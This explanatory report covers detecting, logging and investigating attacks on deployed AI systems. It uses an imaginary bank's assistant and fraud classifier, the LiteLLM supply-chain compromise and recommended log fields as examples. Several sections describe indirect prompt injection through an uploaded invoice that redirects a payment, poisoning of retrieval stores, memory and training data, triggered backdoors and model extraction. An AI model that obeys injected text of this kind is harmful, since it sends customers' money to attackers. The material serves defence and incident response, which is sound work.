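# Defending AI systems in operation: detecting, logging and investigating attacks on learned models

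## What it means for an AI system to be defensible

Organisations employ people to defend their computer systems. These defenders log what the machines do, watch the logs for signs of intrusion, and trace each intrusion back to its cause. A growing share of the software they defend consists of learned models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from numerical weights that engineers fit to data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Examples include the language models behind chat assistants and the classifiers that banks use to flag suspicious payments. Attackers can target the model itself, by crafting an input that makes it produce a wrong output or by planting false examples in its training data, and conventional security methods only partly apply to such attacks.

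Defensibility is how far the people who operate an AI system can detect, reconstruct, explain and repair an attack on it. In practice they have to be able to answer four questions:

- Is an attack under way?
- What did it touch?
- What caused it?
- Is it over?

Defensibility differs from robustness, which is how well a model keeps giving right answers under attack. A model that attackers fool once a week is still fairly defensible if the staff notice each time and can undo the damage. It is more defensible than a model that attackers fool once a year without anyone noticing.

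*On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) divides incident response for AI into much the same steps: detect, investigate, contain, recover. Finding out what an attack affected involves more than it would on an ordinary server. *SoK* (2026), a study of AI in critical infrastructure, argues that responders must examine the model, its data, the prompts and outputs, the sources it retrieves from, the permissions of its tools and its authority to make decisions.

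An imaginary bank uses two learned models. Its customer assistant runs on a language model rented from a supplier. The assistant can look up documents in a retrieval store (a searchable collection from which the software adds text to the model's input), keep notes about customers in a memory, and make payments through a tool. It handles 1,000,000 requests a day. The bank also trains its own fraud classifier and updates it every night on the last 30 days of transactions, each labelled fraudulent or honest.

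Staff can't say that an attack is over until they know what caused it. Suppose an attacker gets a document into the retrieval store, and the language model follows instructions in it. The staff see odd payments and block the account that uploaded the document. The attacker is gone, but the document is still in the store, and the next customer whose question retrieves it will set off the attack again.

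### How engineers train and deploy a learned model

Training begins with a set of examples and a large array of weights, which may initially be random numbers. For the fraud classifier, each example is one past transaction, with the amount, the time, the merchant, the customer's usual habits, and the label. The training program feeds each example through the model, which multiplies and adds inputs and weights to produce a score between 0 and 1. The program compares the score with the label, works out whether a slightly larger or smaller value of each weight would have reduced the error, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. After many passes over the examples, the scores mostly match the labels. The weights may then act like a rule such as "flag three foreign purchases within an hour", even though nobody wrote one.

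Deploying a model means copying its weights onto servers that answer requests, called queries, along with ordinary code that prepares the inputs and acts on the outputs. When a card payment arrives, the code turns it into numbers, the model returns a score, and the code blocks the payment if the score exceeds a threshold chosen by the bank.

When a customer sends the assistant a query, the software combines the bank's standing instructions, the customer's message, notes from the memory and passages from the retrieval store into one long text. The language model continues that text piece by piece, and if the continuation contains a request to use the payment tool, other code makes the payment. Each model's weights change only when someone trains it further or installs a different model, not when it answers a query.

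### What a blue team does

The blue team is the security staff who defend a running system; a red team attacks the system as a test. Blue teams work from telemetry, the records that a system emits while it runs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from ordinary computing of how telemetry is usually used. Each time a computer starts a new process, the operating system logs the event and forwards it to a SIEM (security information and event management), the central store in which analysts search and correlate security records. The analysts run detection rules and statistical tests on these records to find processes that do not belong on the machine, a common sign of malicious software, and a match raises an alert.

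Someone then has to decide whether the alert matters. If it does, the responders determine the "blast radius", meaning everything the attacker reached, and contain the attack. With ransomware, for instance, they find the machines connected to the infected one and take them off the network. They then do forensic work on the isolated machines to find the root cause before making repairs.

The imaginary bank needs alerts because of its scale. An analyst who read one request to the assistant every ten seconds for eight hours would get through 2,880, so reading a full day's traffic would take about 350 analysts.

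Engineers who build models also monitor them, mostly for reasons other than security. *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a survey of 91 practitioners, describes monitoring as the continuous observation of a model in production, with alerts for unwanted behaviour followed by a response. An engineer who sees accuracy fall will usually suspect stale data before an attacker, even though this work resembles a blue team's. The tools are also not always compatible. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, lists opaque model behaviour and the difficulty of connecting monitors to varied production systems among the open problems.

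### Faults without a broken line of code

In July 2001 a computer worm named CodeRed spread through Microsoft's web server software. As Siva Kumar and colleagues recount, it exploited an error in a single line of code, which let an attacker send more data than the program had set aside room for. Engineers could identify the line and correct it. In January 2002 Microsoft stopped all new development for two months to look for similar faults. This work led to the Security Development Lifecycle, which became a standard way of building software.

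A fraudster whose payments score just below the bank's fraud threshold has sent the bank only valid payment requests. The program ran as its developers intended, no file changed, and no one stole a password. The error lies in the model's weights, but no one can trace it to particular weights.

Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, explains why code coverage, a standard measure in software testing, fails for neural networks. Coverage is the share of a program's lines that the tests have run. A single prediction by a neural network runs nearly all the lines, because the program consists largely of matrix multiplications that are the same for every input. Knowing which lines ran therefore tells us almost nothing about which part of the learned behaviour produced the answer. Counting active neurons (the network's small computing units) helps only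 somewhat, because the learned logic sits in complex arrangements of many neurons.

Papernot adds that a typical classifier cannot decline to answer. He imagines a medical insurer's model that sorts people into high risk of cancer, high risk of diabetes, and low risk. Given the records of someone whose only condition is short-sightedness, it must still pick one of the three. The answer is wrong even though the model is working as designed, and an attacker who searches for such inputs is using the model as its interface allows.

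Attackers can get in just as easily through training data. In 2016 Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that learned from its exchanges with Twitter users. Hostile users exploited this without having to break into anything, because Microsoft intended the public to send Tay messages. Microsoft took Tay offline within 24 hours.

The contrast with ordinary software is one of degree. Criminals also abuse conventional systems through permitted actions, such as logging in with a stolen password, and some attacks on AI systems leave a tampered file that conventional tools will find. With a model, investigators lose the last step of the usual investigation, in which they find the defect, correct it and know that the correction holds. Siva Kumar and colleagues point out that it was unclear how to check that a "patched" model performs as well as the old one and no longer has the old weakness.

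### Three ways in which a deployed system changes

Investigators compare what a system did during an attack with what it normally does, and often want to rerun the suspicious request. Both steps depend on the system having stayed the same, but AI systems in service change in three ways.

**Weight updates.** The bank's fraud classifier gets new weights every night. The newest day of transactions replaces the oldest in the 30-day training window, so about 3 percent of the data changes each night (if daily volumes are even), and after 30 nights none of the original transactions remain. False examples can enter with the new transactions. Papernot suggested that the operator compare each updated model with the current one on data held back from training, and discard the update and its batch of data if performance has shifted too much. He claimed only that this makes attacks harder, because the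 attacker must now move gradually. However, a gradual attack is harder to distinguish from drift, the change that any model in service shows as the world around it changes.

**Growth of the memory or the retrieval store.** Even with identical weights, the assistant can answer the same question differently on Tuesday than on Monday because an employee has uploaded a new fee schedule or the assistant has saved a note about the customer. Comparing the model file with last week's copy will not reveal the change. To reconstruct Monday's answer, the bank needs the documents and notes as they were on Monday.

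The supplier can replace the language model that answers the bank's requests without changing the address the bank sends them to. Tone, length and willingness to use the payment tool may all change overnight for this harmless reason, and the bank's baseline (its record of normal behaviour) then describes a model it no longer uses. Suppliers often let a customer stay on a fixed version for a while, but they also retire old versions, and the bank then cannot rerun an old request on the model that first answered it.

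### Where the idea came from

Papernot, then at Google Brain, made the early case for auditing in a keynote at a security workshop in October 2018. He asked what each of the design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder had set down decades earlier for secure computers would mean for machine learning. One of them, compromise recording, holds that a reliable record of a break-in can sometimes replace elaborate measures to prevent it. Papernot thought this especially hard to achieve for learned models, because researchers poorly understood how a model's training shapes its behaviour in use. He proposed keeping better records and using an analyser to search them afterwards for violations of a security policy. The policy has to be set first because it determines what is worth logging.

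Privacy was the one area where he could point to working audits, and the reason is instructive. Researchers there had an exact definition of what they wanted, called differential privacy. A training procedure *M* satisfies it if, for any two datasets *d* and *d′* that differ in one record, and any set of outcomes *S*,

Pr[*M*(*d*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*d′*) ∈ *S*].

A small ε means that adding or removing one person's record hardly affects the result. Because ε is a number, software can log how much each training step uses and compare the total with a budget. Papernot knew of no such formula for the requirement that a model do its intended task and nothing else. He also left open whether an operator could ever tell the queries of someone copying a model from those of a legitimate user.

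Microsoft (2019) made a similar demand from an engineering perspective. In a paper announced in February 2019, which its download page still describes as "early thinking", the company called for AI with built-in forensic capabilities. In its summary of the paper, Microsoft says engineers should be able to establish when a classifier made a decision, what data influenced it, and whether that data was trustworthy. It also warns that malicious training data can go from low-confidence to trusted over time if there is enough of it in the right format. This is still a good list of what an investigator would want, but it was a goal, and the summary does not explain how to find the data behind a given decision.

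Siva Kumar and seven colleagues at Microsoft then interviewed 28 organisations, 18 of them with more than 1,000 employees, about the security of their machine learning systems. At each one they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure these systems. The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28, which is consistent only if the three government bodies that gave no satisfactory answer are counted as lacking the tools. Five of the 28 claimed a working knowledge of attacks on models, which one interviewee called an "unknown unknown", and six were ready to assign staff to the problem.

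The paper concludes that machine learning environments were "illegible" to security analysts, meaning that they yielded no operational information an analyst could use. It recommends that developers run the attacks they fear most against their own system, check that the resulting events in the telemetry can be traced to the attack, and export those events to the SIEM. It mostly raises questions about forensics, beginning with which items to collect: the model file, the queries, the training data or the hardware.

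The sample was small and came mostly from the United States and Europe. It left out startups and leaned towards security-sensitive fields, with ten cybersecurity organisations among the 28. Such organisations are likely to be better prepared than most, so the result probably overstates how ready the industry was at the time. The interviews also took place before assistants like the bank's became common.

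### How prepared operators are now

AI systems have since become somewhat easier for defenders to inspect. Microsoft's *Enable Diagnostic Logging for AI Services and Agents* describes how customers can send activity logs from its AI services to a central store, where Sentinel, Microsoft's SIEM product, analyses them alongside other security records. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reports that Microsoft also published a playbook for AI forensics in June 2026. But *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from July 2026, still lists standard playbooks and tools for detection and investigation as unfinished work.

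The broadest recent evidence on readiness is a poll by the professional association ISACA (2026) of more than 3,400 people in IT audit, governance, cybersecurity, privacy and emerging technology. Asked how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident, 56 percent did not know, 32 percent thought it could do so within an hour, and 7 percent said it would take longer. Only 43 percent had high confidence that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leadership or regulators, while 27 percent had little or none. ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* also reports that 12 percent have a documented and regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI.

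The poll collected opinions and did not time any shutdowns. An auditor who answers "do not know" may work in the same organisation as an engineer who does know. The poll's definition of "AI system" also includes the writing tools that office staff use, for which stopping an attack on a model is a minor concern. ISACA also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells training and credentials in AI security. Still, it matters in an emergency who knows how to switch a system off, and the 12 percent figure concerns a procedure that an organisation either has and tests or does not.

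The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), conducted between August and December 2025, found that 31 percent of businesses were using, adopting or considering AI. Of those, 24 percent had security measures in place for its risks. Because the group includes firms that had only considered AI, the 24 percent figure understates how common such measures are among actual users.

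Attacks on AI systems, which one analyst described to Siva Kumar and colleagues as "futuristic", now happen in practice. In IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026), more than 20 percent of organisations reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. All 602 organisations in the study had suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026, so the figure is a share of breached organisations, not of all organisations.

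## Mapping the points of attack and the traces they leave

To watch for attacks on its two models, the bank first needs a list of the places where an attack could enter. Its staff can make it by following the data through each system, from the training examples to the final action, and noting at each step who can change the data and who keeps a record.

### From training data to payment

The fraud classifier's path starts with customers' and merchants' payments, which become its training examples. Suppose the bank labels a payment as legitimate unless a customer disputes it or an analyst marks it as fraud. Each nightly update produces a checkpoint, a saved copy of the new weights, which the bank's servers use the next day. The bank runs all these steps itself, so it can keep records of each one.

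The supplier gathered the training data, trained the assistant's language model and runs it on its own servers, so the bank sees only the text that goes in and comes out. Bank staff write the standing instructions, customers write the messages, and the memory holds notes from earlier conversations. The retrieval store holds the bank's own fee schedules and documents from outside, such as invoices that customers upload. Ordinary software connects these parts to each other and to the payment system, and much of it is open-source packages that people outside the bank maintain.

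The two paths also meet, because payments made by the assistant go through the fraud classifier and then into its training data. If an attacker tricks the assistant into making payments that nobody disputes, the classifier will learn to treat similar payments as legitimate.

### Attacks through requests and documents

The names of most attack classes follow NIST AI 100-2, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, shares its title with the Microsoft interview study.

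**Evasion** means crafting an input so that a trained model gives a wrong answer. At the bank, this could be a fraudulent payment that the classifier scores as honest. The bank records the payment and its score, but because the score is low, nobody looks at the payment until a customer complains. A fraudster who tests many variations on the live classifier leaves those attempts in the records too. However, *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), an early guide from Microsoft, warned that attackers can sometimes do this testing offline on a similar model. The target's operator then sees no test traffic.

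The same guide describes attackers who send inputs that cause many false positives, so that analysts can't pick out the real alerts. The bank would notice the surge in alerts at once, but might miss the fraud it was meant to hide.

**Prompt injection** is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, a bank customer types the text into the assistant, and the bank can record the message under that customer's account, together with the answer and any payment. In the indirect form, the text arrives in a document that the model reads, such as an invoice. The attacker may never contact the assistant, and the fraudulent payment may be made from the victim's account. To find the source, an investigator needs to know which passages the model read before it answered, and who supplied them.

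**Poisoning of the retrieval store or memory** plants text that the assistant will use later. The text may contain an injection or just false information, such as a wrong account number for paying fees. How soon the harm appears depends on how often the software retrieves the text. At a million requests a day, if a poisoned document comes up in one of every 10,000 requests, the software will retrieve it about every 14 minutes. If the document covers a rare procedure that comes up once in ten million requests, the first retrieval will take ten days on average. A poisoned note in one customer's memory may have no effect until that customer returns.

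### Attacks on training

Poisoning the training data changes what a model learns. An attacker who targets the fraud classifier may not need access to the database, because payments from the attacker's own accounts enter it anyway. The bank then labels those payments as honest if nobody disputes them. The harm can begin after the next nightly update, although a patient attacker may wait longer. The planted examples leave the training window after 30 days, and the evidence is lost unless the bank archives them.

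The break-in can also happen at another company. Marshall and colleagues give the example of a firm that trains on oil futures prices from a trusted website. Attackers break into the website and change the prices, and the firm trains on the false data. The firm's security logs contain no sign of an intrusion, because the evidence is on the website's servers.

A **backdoor** is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data, where the behaviour is planted, and the data the model later receives, which must contain the trigger. If a supplier trained the model, the bank can't see the behaviour being planted. It may record the request that contains the trigger, but its staff won't recognise the trigger unless they already know what it is.

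### Attacks that copy a model or expose its data

Model extraction means copying a model's abilities by collecting its answers. A copy of the fraud classifier would help an attacker evade the original. Marshall and colleagues explain in their guide to ranking such threats that an attacker can use a copied model to develop new attacks entirely offline. When someone copies the assistant's language model through the bank, the evidence may be split between the bank and the model's supplier. The bank knows which customer sent each query. The supplier can compare traffic from many client companies, but may see only that the queries came from the bank.

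An attacker may also try to infer private training data. Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in the training set, while reconstruction tries to recover the data itself. Outsiders learn little from a fraud classifier that only accepts or declines payments, but an employee or partner who can query it for exact scores can learn more. The bank may have logged the queries, but the attacker analyzes the answers on a separate computer, so the bank has no record of whether the attack succeeded.

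Conventional compromise covers stolen passwords, tampered packages and break-ins to servers. The map includes it because an intruder who can change the training data or replace a checkpoint can alter the model's behavior without crafting inputs to fool it.

At the bank, the attack classes differ as follows. The delay runs from the attacker's entry to the first harm.

| Attack | Where it enters | Access needed | Trace | Who holds the trace | Delay |
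|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | A payment sent to the fraud classifier | A card or account | The payment, its score and any later dispute; tests only if they used the live system | Bank; attacker for offline tests | Seconds |
| Direct prompt injection | A customer's message | A customer login | The message, answer and tool call | Bank, and the supplier if it keeps the text | Seconds |
| Indirect prompt injection | A document the assistant reads | A way to get text into that document | The passage and its source | Bank, if it saves what the model read | Seconds after the model reads it |
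| Poisoning of retrieval store or memory | An uploaded document or saved note | Upload rights, or a conversation that the assistant saves | The stored text and the record of who added it | Bank | Minutes to months |
| Poisoning of training data | Labelled payments | Ordinary accounts, or write access to the data | The planted examples | Bank, for 30 days without an archive; an outside data provider for a break-in there | Next nightly update at the earliest |
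| Backdoored supplied model | The supplier's training or software | Control of training data, weights or code | Training records; later, a request containing the trigger | Supplier for the training; bank for the request | No upper limit |
| Extraction | Queries to either model | A login or stolen key | The queries and answers | Bank and supplier | Until the attacker has enough answers and uses the copy |
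| Inference of private training data | Queries to either model | Query access, preferably with scores | The queries, but not what the attacker concluded | Bank and supplier | Until the attacker has enough answers |
| Conventional compromise | Packages, build servers or accounts | A tampered package, stolen password or software fault | Package versions, files, logins and network connections | Bank, package index and software maintainers | Minutes for theft; no limit for later misuse |

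### How NIST and MITRE divide attacks

NIST AI 100-2 separates predictive AI, such as the fraud classifier, from generative AI, such as the assistant's language model. Within each, it sorts attacks by the stage of the system's life and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. For predictive systems, the goals are to disrupt the service, corrupt the output or expose private information. For generative systems, it adds a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting around the limits on what a model may do.

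The attacker's goal is often unclear when an alert first comes in. For example, the NIST index lists prompt injection under all four goals with the same identifier, NISTAML.018, so an analyst who applies that label still doesn't know whether the attacker wanted to steal data or stop the service. The attacker's knowledge of the model is just as hard to establish, because someone who has the classifier's weights and someone who guesses well could send the same payment.

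The capabilities are more useful to a defender. NIST lists six for predictive systems: control of the training data, the model, the source code or the inputs the model receives in use; the ability to query the model; and a limit on whether the attacker can choose the training labels. Most correspond to permissions the bank can look up, such as who can write to the training database.

NIST's categories do not cover traces, record holders or delays. The document also leaves attacks on the underlying computer platform to conventional security taxonomies. Since June 2025, NIST's web page for the document has carried a notice of an error on the page where the index begins, so readers should check for corrections before using the identifiers in alerts.

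MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, maintains a catalogue called ATLAS that describes an attack as a series of steps. It is organised by tactics, which are the attacker's goals at each step, such as gaining entry, staying in the system or getting data out. Under each tactic it lists techniques, the specific ways of achieving that goal. MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its catalogue of conventional intrusions, so many security analysts will find the layout familiar. ATLAS also lists some conventional techniques, such as phishing, that have no entry in the NIST index.

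One ATLAS tactic, AI attack staging, includes training a substitute model and crafting inputs against it. An attacker can do both on a private computer, so these techniques may leave no traces for the bank to search for, even if it lists them on its map. ATLAS includes real cases and ways to reduce the risk, but no public catalogue can list which records the bank's supplier keeps or how long the bank's own database retains a poisoned example. MITRE revises ATLAS, so analysts should note the version when they label an incident.

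The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project, has tried to connect such catalogues to incident response. Its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) matches ATLAS techniques to five designs of language model system, including ones with memory, retrieval and the ability to act. The bank's assistant has all three, so the bank's staff would need to combine the technique lists for several designs. The framework also groups drift and evasion together as performance failures. This is a sensible place to start, because responders often see that a model has got worse before they know why.

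### How the LiteLLM compromise reached AI systems

LiteLLM is an open-source package that connects applications to AI services. In March 2026 attackers used it to steal passwords and keys, without having to fool or poison a model.

In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), trace the attack to Trivy, a tool that checks software for security faults. LiteLLM's build system installed Trivy without pinning it to an exact version, and attackers had already tampered with the tool. When the altered tool ran, it could read the credentials for publishing LiteLLM, because every stage of the build shared one environment and the credentials were stored there long-term.

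On 24 March attackers published two altered versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index from which Python developers install packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the added code searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Some victims had not chosen to install LiteLLM; other AI packages installed it automatically. The official LiteLLM container image was not affected because its developers had pinned its packages to specific versions.

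The attack left the traces of a conventional intrusion: a version number in the build logs, an unfamiliar file and connections to the false address. But engineers found it partly by luck. The security company SOCRadar reports in *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) that a bug in the malicious code started so many processes that machines ran out of memory, and engineers traced the crashes to the package.

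Accounts differ on how long the altered versions were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with the first user report after 1 hour and 19 minutes. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI carried out the quarantine. It also fits the download count better. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the altered versions, but at its estimated rate of about 1,700 installs a minute for all versions, there would have been only about 68,000 in 40 minutes.

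The difference matters when searching old logs. Suppose the bank runs 20 builds a day at independent random times, and each installs the newest LiteLLM. The chance that at least one build fell within the window is about 43 percent for a 40-minute window and 89 percent for one of 2 hours and 32 minutes. LiteLLM sensibly advised users to check installations up to 16:00 UTC, but the scanning scripts on the same page stop at 12:44 by default. If PyPI's count starts with the first upload at 10:39, the quarantine came at 13:11, and the scripts miss the last 27 minutes of the window.

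Even the longer window may cover only the end of the attack. SOCRadar examined records on 2,188 organisations whose files appeared in the stolen data. For 95 percent of them, the collection had begun before 24 March, which suggests the data was stolen through the altered Trivy rather than through LiteLLM. Keys for OpenAI's services appeared in the data of 157 organisations. SOCRadar, which sells security monitoring, describes its figures as potential exposure, not confirmed victims. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* reports a similar estimate from another company, Hudson Rock, which found 2,488 business domains. Both analyses describe about 434,000 files, so they probably draw on the same stolen data and don't independently confirm each other.

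One victim was Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Fortune (2026) reports that Mercor confirmed a breach linked to the LiteLLM attack, but that claims that customers' datasets were exposed were unconfirmed. Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor*, citing WIRED, says Meta paused work with Mercor indefinitely. An AI developer in Meta's position depends on its supplier's investigators to find out what the attackers took.

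If the bank had installed one of the altered packages, the thieves could have stolen the bank's key to the supplier's language model and queried the model at the bank's expense. A database password might have let them change the retrieval store or the fraud training data. The bank's staff would then have seen what looked like a poisoning attack, but the evidence of its cause would have been in a build log from weeks earlier.

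### What the bank should defend first

The bank can rank its entry points by the worst harm an attacker could do through each, then check whether an attack would leave a trace the bank could obtain. The ranking below assumes that the payment tool lets customers pay only from their own accounts.

| Rank | Entry point | Worst harm | Trace available to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Software packages and credentials | Control of data, models and payments | Yes |
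| 2 | Retrieval store and memory, including indirect prompt injection | Wrong payments from many customers' accounts | Yes, if the bank saves what the model read |
| 3 | Supplied language model | Hidden behaviour that affects any customer | **None** before the trigger appears |
| 4 | Fraud training data | A type of fraud that passes for weeks | Yes, for 30 days without an archive |
| 5 | Payments sent to the fraud classifier | Repeated fraud, one payment at a time | **None** of offline preparation; the payments themselves remain |
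| 6 | Queries that reveal training data | Exposure of customers' private records | Queries only; **none** of success |
| 7 | Queries that copy a model | Easier evasion later, or a loss to the supplier | Queries only; **none** of the copy's later use |
| 8 | Customers' direct messages | Misuse of the attacker's own account | Yes |

Packages and credentials come first because they give access to almost everything else, and because the bank can start with tools it already has. It can pin package versions and keep build logs. PyPI also recommends waiting, for example three days, before installing a new release. A three-day wait would have kept out both altered versions of LiteLLM, although urgent security fixes need an exception.

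The retrieval store and memory come next because the harm could spread to many customers and the bank can collect the missing evidence itself by recording which passages the model read.

A backdoor in the supplied model could do as much damage, but more monitoring at the bank would not reveal it before the trigger appears in an input. The bank would do better to limit how much the assistant can pay without a customer's confirmation, and to ask the supplier for its training and version records before signing the contract. If the assistant could only answer questions, not make payments, both the supplied model and the retrieval store would rank below the fraud training data.

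## Deciding what to record and keeping the records trustworthy

If the bank's assistant pays the wrong account, investigators will want to know what the language model read beforehand. They can find this in a record of use, provided the software writes one each time a model handles a request. If the fraud classifier starts to miss a type of fraud it used to catch, investigators need a record of its lineage, meaning the data, code and earlier model that produced its weights. The bank has to design both records before an attack because some of the evidence is lost within seconds.

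### Records of use and of lineage

A useful record of one request contains:

- the identity of whoever sent it, and the time
- the full assembled input, including the standing instructions and any notes from memory
- the retrieved documents
- the output and any tool calls
- the model version and the sampling settings
- a trace identifier, which is a label that every program handling the request copies into its own log

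Sampling settings matter because a language model's software picks each piece of text partly at random. One setting, the temperature, controls how random the choice is. CoSAI warns that a model will generally not repeat an output exactly when given the same input again, so investigators need the original output.

The fraud classifier needs a lineage record for every nightly update. Each record should identify the batches of transactions and their sources, the labels, the version of the training code, the parent checkpoint if training started from earlier weights, and whoever approved the result. Investigators can then compare checkpoints to narrow down the cause of a fault.

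The bank needs to record the label each payment had at each training run, because labels can change. It may label a payment honest on Monday and relabel it fraud three weeks later, when the customer disputes it. If the database holds only the current label, the bank can't tell what the model learned on Monday. To save space, the bank can store each day's transactions themselves only once and have the lineage records for the 30 consecutive training windows that include them refer to that copy.

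CoSAI also recommends tracking which user inputs end up in training data. If each training example taken from user input carries the trace identifier of the original request, an investigator who finds a suspicious example can look up the conversation it came from.

Microsoft's security guidance for AI recommends a central registry of each model's origin, test results and approval history. It also recommends that different people develop, review and deploy a model, and that the business owner sign off before the model goes into use. This sign-off works for a new model from a supplier but is poorly suited to a classifier that changes every night. For that classifier, the bank could have people approve the training procedure and the tests, let software approve each update that passes, and record the tests run on each update.

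### Which question each field answers

CoSAI's incident response framework, dated 27 October 2025 (one line misprints the year as 2026), lists twelve fields for AI logs. For the bank, they answer these questions:

| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| timestamp | In what order did things happen? |
| identity | Which person or program acted? |
| prompt_text | What did the model read? |
| completion_text | What did it answer, and did the answer leak anything? |
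| model_name/version | Which model answered, and had the bank approved it? |
| token_usage | Is someone collecting answers in bulk or trying to exhaust the service? |
| latency_ms | Is the service under unusual strain? |
| retrieved_docs | Which documents could have carried a false fact or an instruction? |
| tool_calls | What did the assistant do? |
| confidence_score | How sure was the model? |
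| drift_metrics | Have inputs or outputs moved away from the baseline? |
| trace_id/session_id | Which entries in other logs belong to the same request? |

The bank has to capture prompt_text after its software has assembled all the parts of the prompt, just before the software sends it to the supplier. A logger in the chat window records only the customer's message, so it misses an instruction hidden in an invoice.

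Two of the fields, confidence and drift, fit the fraud classifier better than the assistant. The classifier scores every payment, whereas a language model's supplier may not return any measure of confidence. Drift describes many requests together, so it belongs in a daily summary rather than in each record. CoSAI presents the list as partial, and it omits the sampling settings, although CoSAI's forensics advice asks for the parameters used with each prompt.

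The framework also describes ten types of telemetry. Six record events: model requests, tool calls, agent steps, document retrieval steps, messages in the Model Context Protocol (a common way of connecting models to tools and data), and system changes such as deployments and shutdowns. The other four record judgements about those events: suspected prompt injection, risky content, drift, and confirmed or suspected incidents. If storage is short, the bank should keep the events first, because an analyst can run a better detector on old requests later, but an old alert is almost impossible to check without its request.

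### A complete record of one request

Suppose a customer uploads an invoice and asks the assistant to pay it. The record below uses field names from *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* by OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for telemetry. A span is a record of one operation. In practice, the software would write separate spans for the retrieval, the model's work and the payment, and link them by the trace identifier. A dash marks an entry that has no field of its own in these conventions.

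| Entry | OpenTelemetry field | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Time and duration | — (part of every span) | 5 October 2026, 09:14:07 UTC; 2,140 ms |
| Trace identifier | — (part of every span) | 7c1e52a904 |
| Conversation | gen_ai.conversation.id | conv-7731 |
| Identity | — | Customer 20418833, logged in through the phone app |
| Model requested | gen_ai.request.model | assistant-latest |
| Model that answered | gen_ai.response.model | assistant-2026-09-14 |
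| Sampling settings | gen_ai.request.temperature; gen_ai.request.seed | 0.2; 1187 |
| Standing instructions | gen_ai.system_instructions | Full text of version 41 |
| Messages | gen_ai.input.messages | The customer's request, one memory note and two retrieved passages, all in full |
| Retrieved documents | gen_ai.retrieval.documents | Invoice 88213, relevance 0.91; fee schedule, relevance 0.44 |
| Document versions and sources | — | A hash of each passage; the customer uploaded the invoice at 09:13:40 |
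| Tool | gen_ai.tool.name | make_payment |
| Payment details | gen_ai.tool.call.arguments | €480 to the account ending 2291 |
| Result | gen_ai.tool.call.result | Accepted as payment 55190 |
| Output | gen_ai.output.messages | "I have paid your €480 invoice." |
| Length in tokens (pieces of text) | gen_ai.usage.input_tokens; gen_ai.usage.output_tokens | 4,812; 96 |
| Link to the previous record | — | Hash of the previous record |

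An investigator would start by comparing the payment with the invoice. If the invoice prints an account ending 7045 under the merchant's name, and the number ending 2291 appears only in a sentence addressed to the assistant, the investigator has found an indirect prompt injection. They can then search the other records for the same sentence.

The two model entries help the bank notice when a supplier silently replaces a model. One records the name the bank requested, "assistant-latest", and the other records the version given in the supplier's reply. However, the bank relies on the supplier to change the version name whenever it changes the weights. If the supplier keeps the same name, the record will not show the change.

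OpenTelemetry's minimum entry for a retrieved document is an identifier and a relevance score. That isn't enough if someone later edits the document, because the identifier then points to the new text. The bank adds a hash, a short number calculated from the text, to show whether the passage has changed. It also has to keep the old version, since nobody can recover the text from the hash.

### Recording metadata or recording content

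The bank could save space by keeping only metadata, such as times, identities, model names, document identifiers and lengths. If the metadata takes 1 kB per request and the full record takes 20 kB, this would cut storage by 95%.

| | Metadata only | Full content |
|---|---|---|
| Size of one record | 1 kB | 20 kB |
| Each day | 1 GB | 20 GB |
| Six months (183 days) | 183 GB | about 3.7 TB |
| Shows that the payment tool ran | Yes | Yes |
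| Shows the injected instruction | **No** | Yes |

With metadata alone, the investigator would see that the assistant read invoice 88213 and then used the payment tool. The payment system would supply the account number. The investigator would still need the invoice itself to learn why the payment went to that account, and the invoice may have changed or disappeared by then.

An ordinary hard disk can hold 3.7 TB, but indexing that much text in a SIEM can cost far more than storing it, because vendors often charge by volume. Much of the text repeats. If 8 kB of each input consists of standing instructions and another 8 kB comes from documents, the bank can archive each version of these once and store only their hashes in the request records. That leaves about 4 kB a request, or 732 GB in six months, plus the archive. The bank must then keep every archived version for as long as any record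 refers to it.

Keeping a random sample of requests also saves space. Engineers often do this when they only want to monitor speed and errors, but it works badly for investigations. If the bank keeps 1 percent of requests, an attack that takes ten requests has only about a 10 percent chance of leaving even one full record. Truncating long messages carries a similar risk, because the injected sentence may be in the part the software cuts off.

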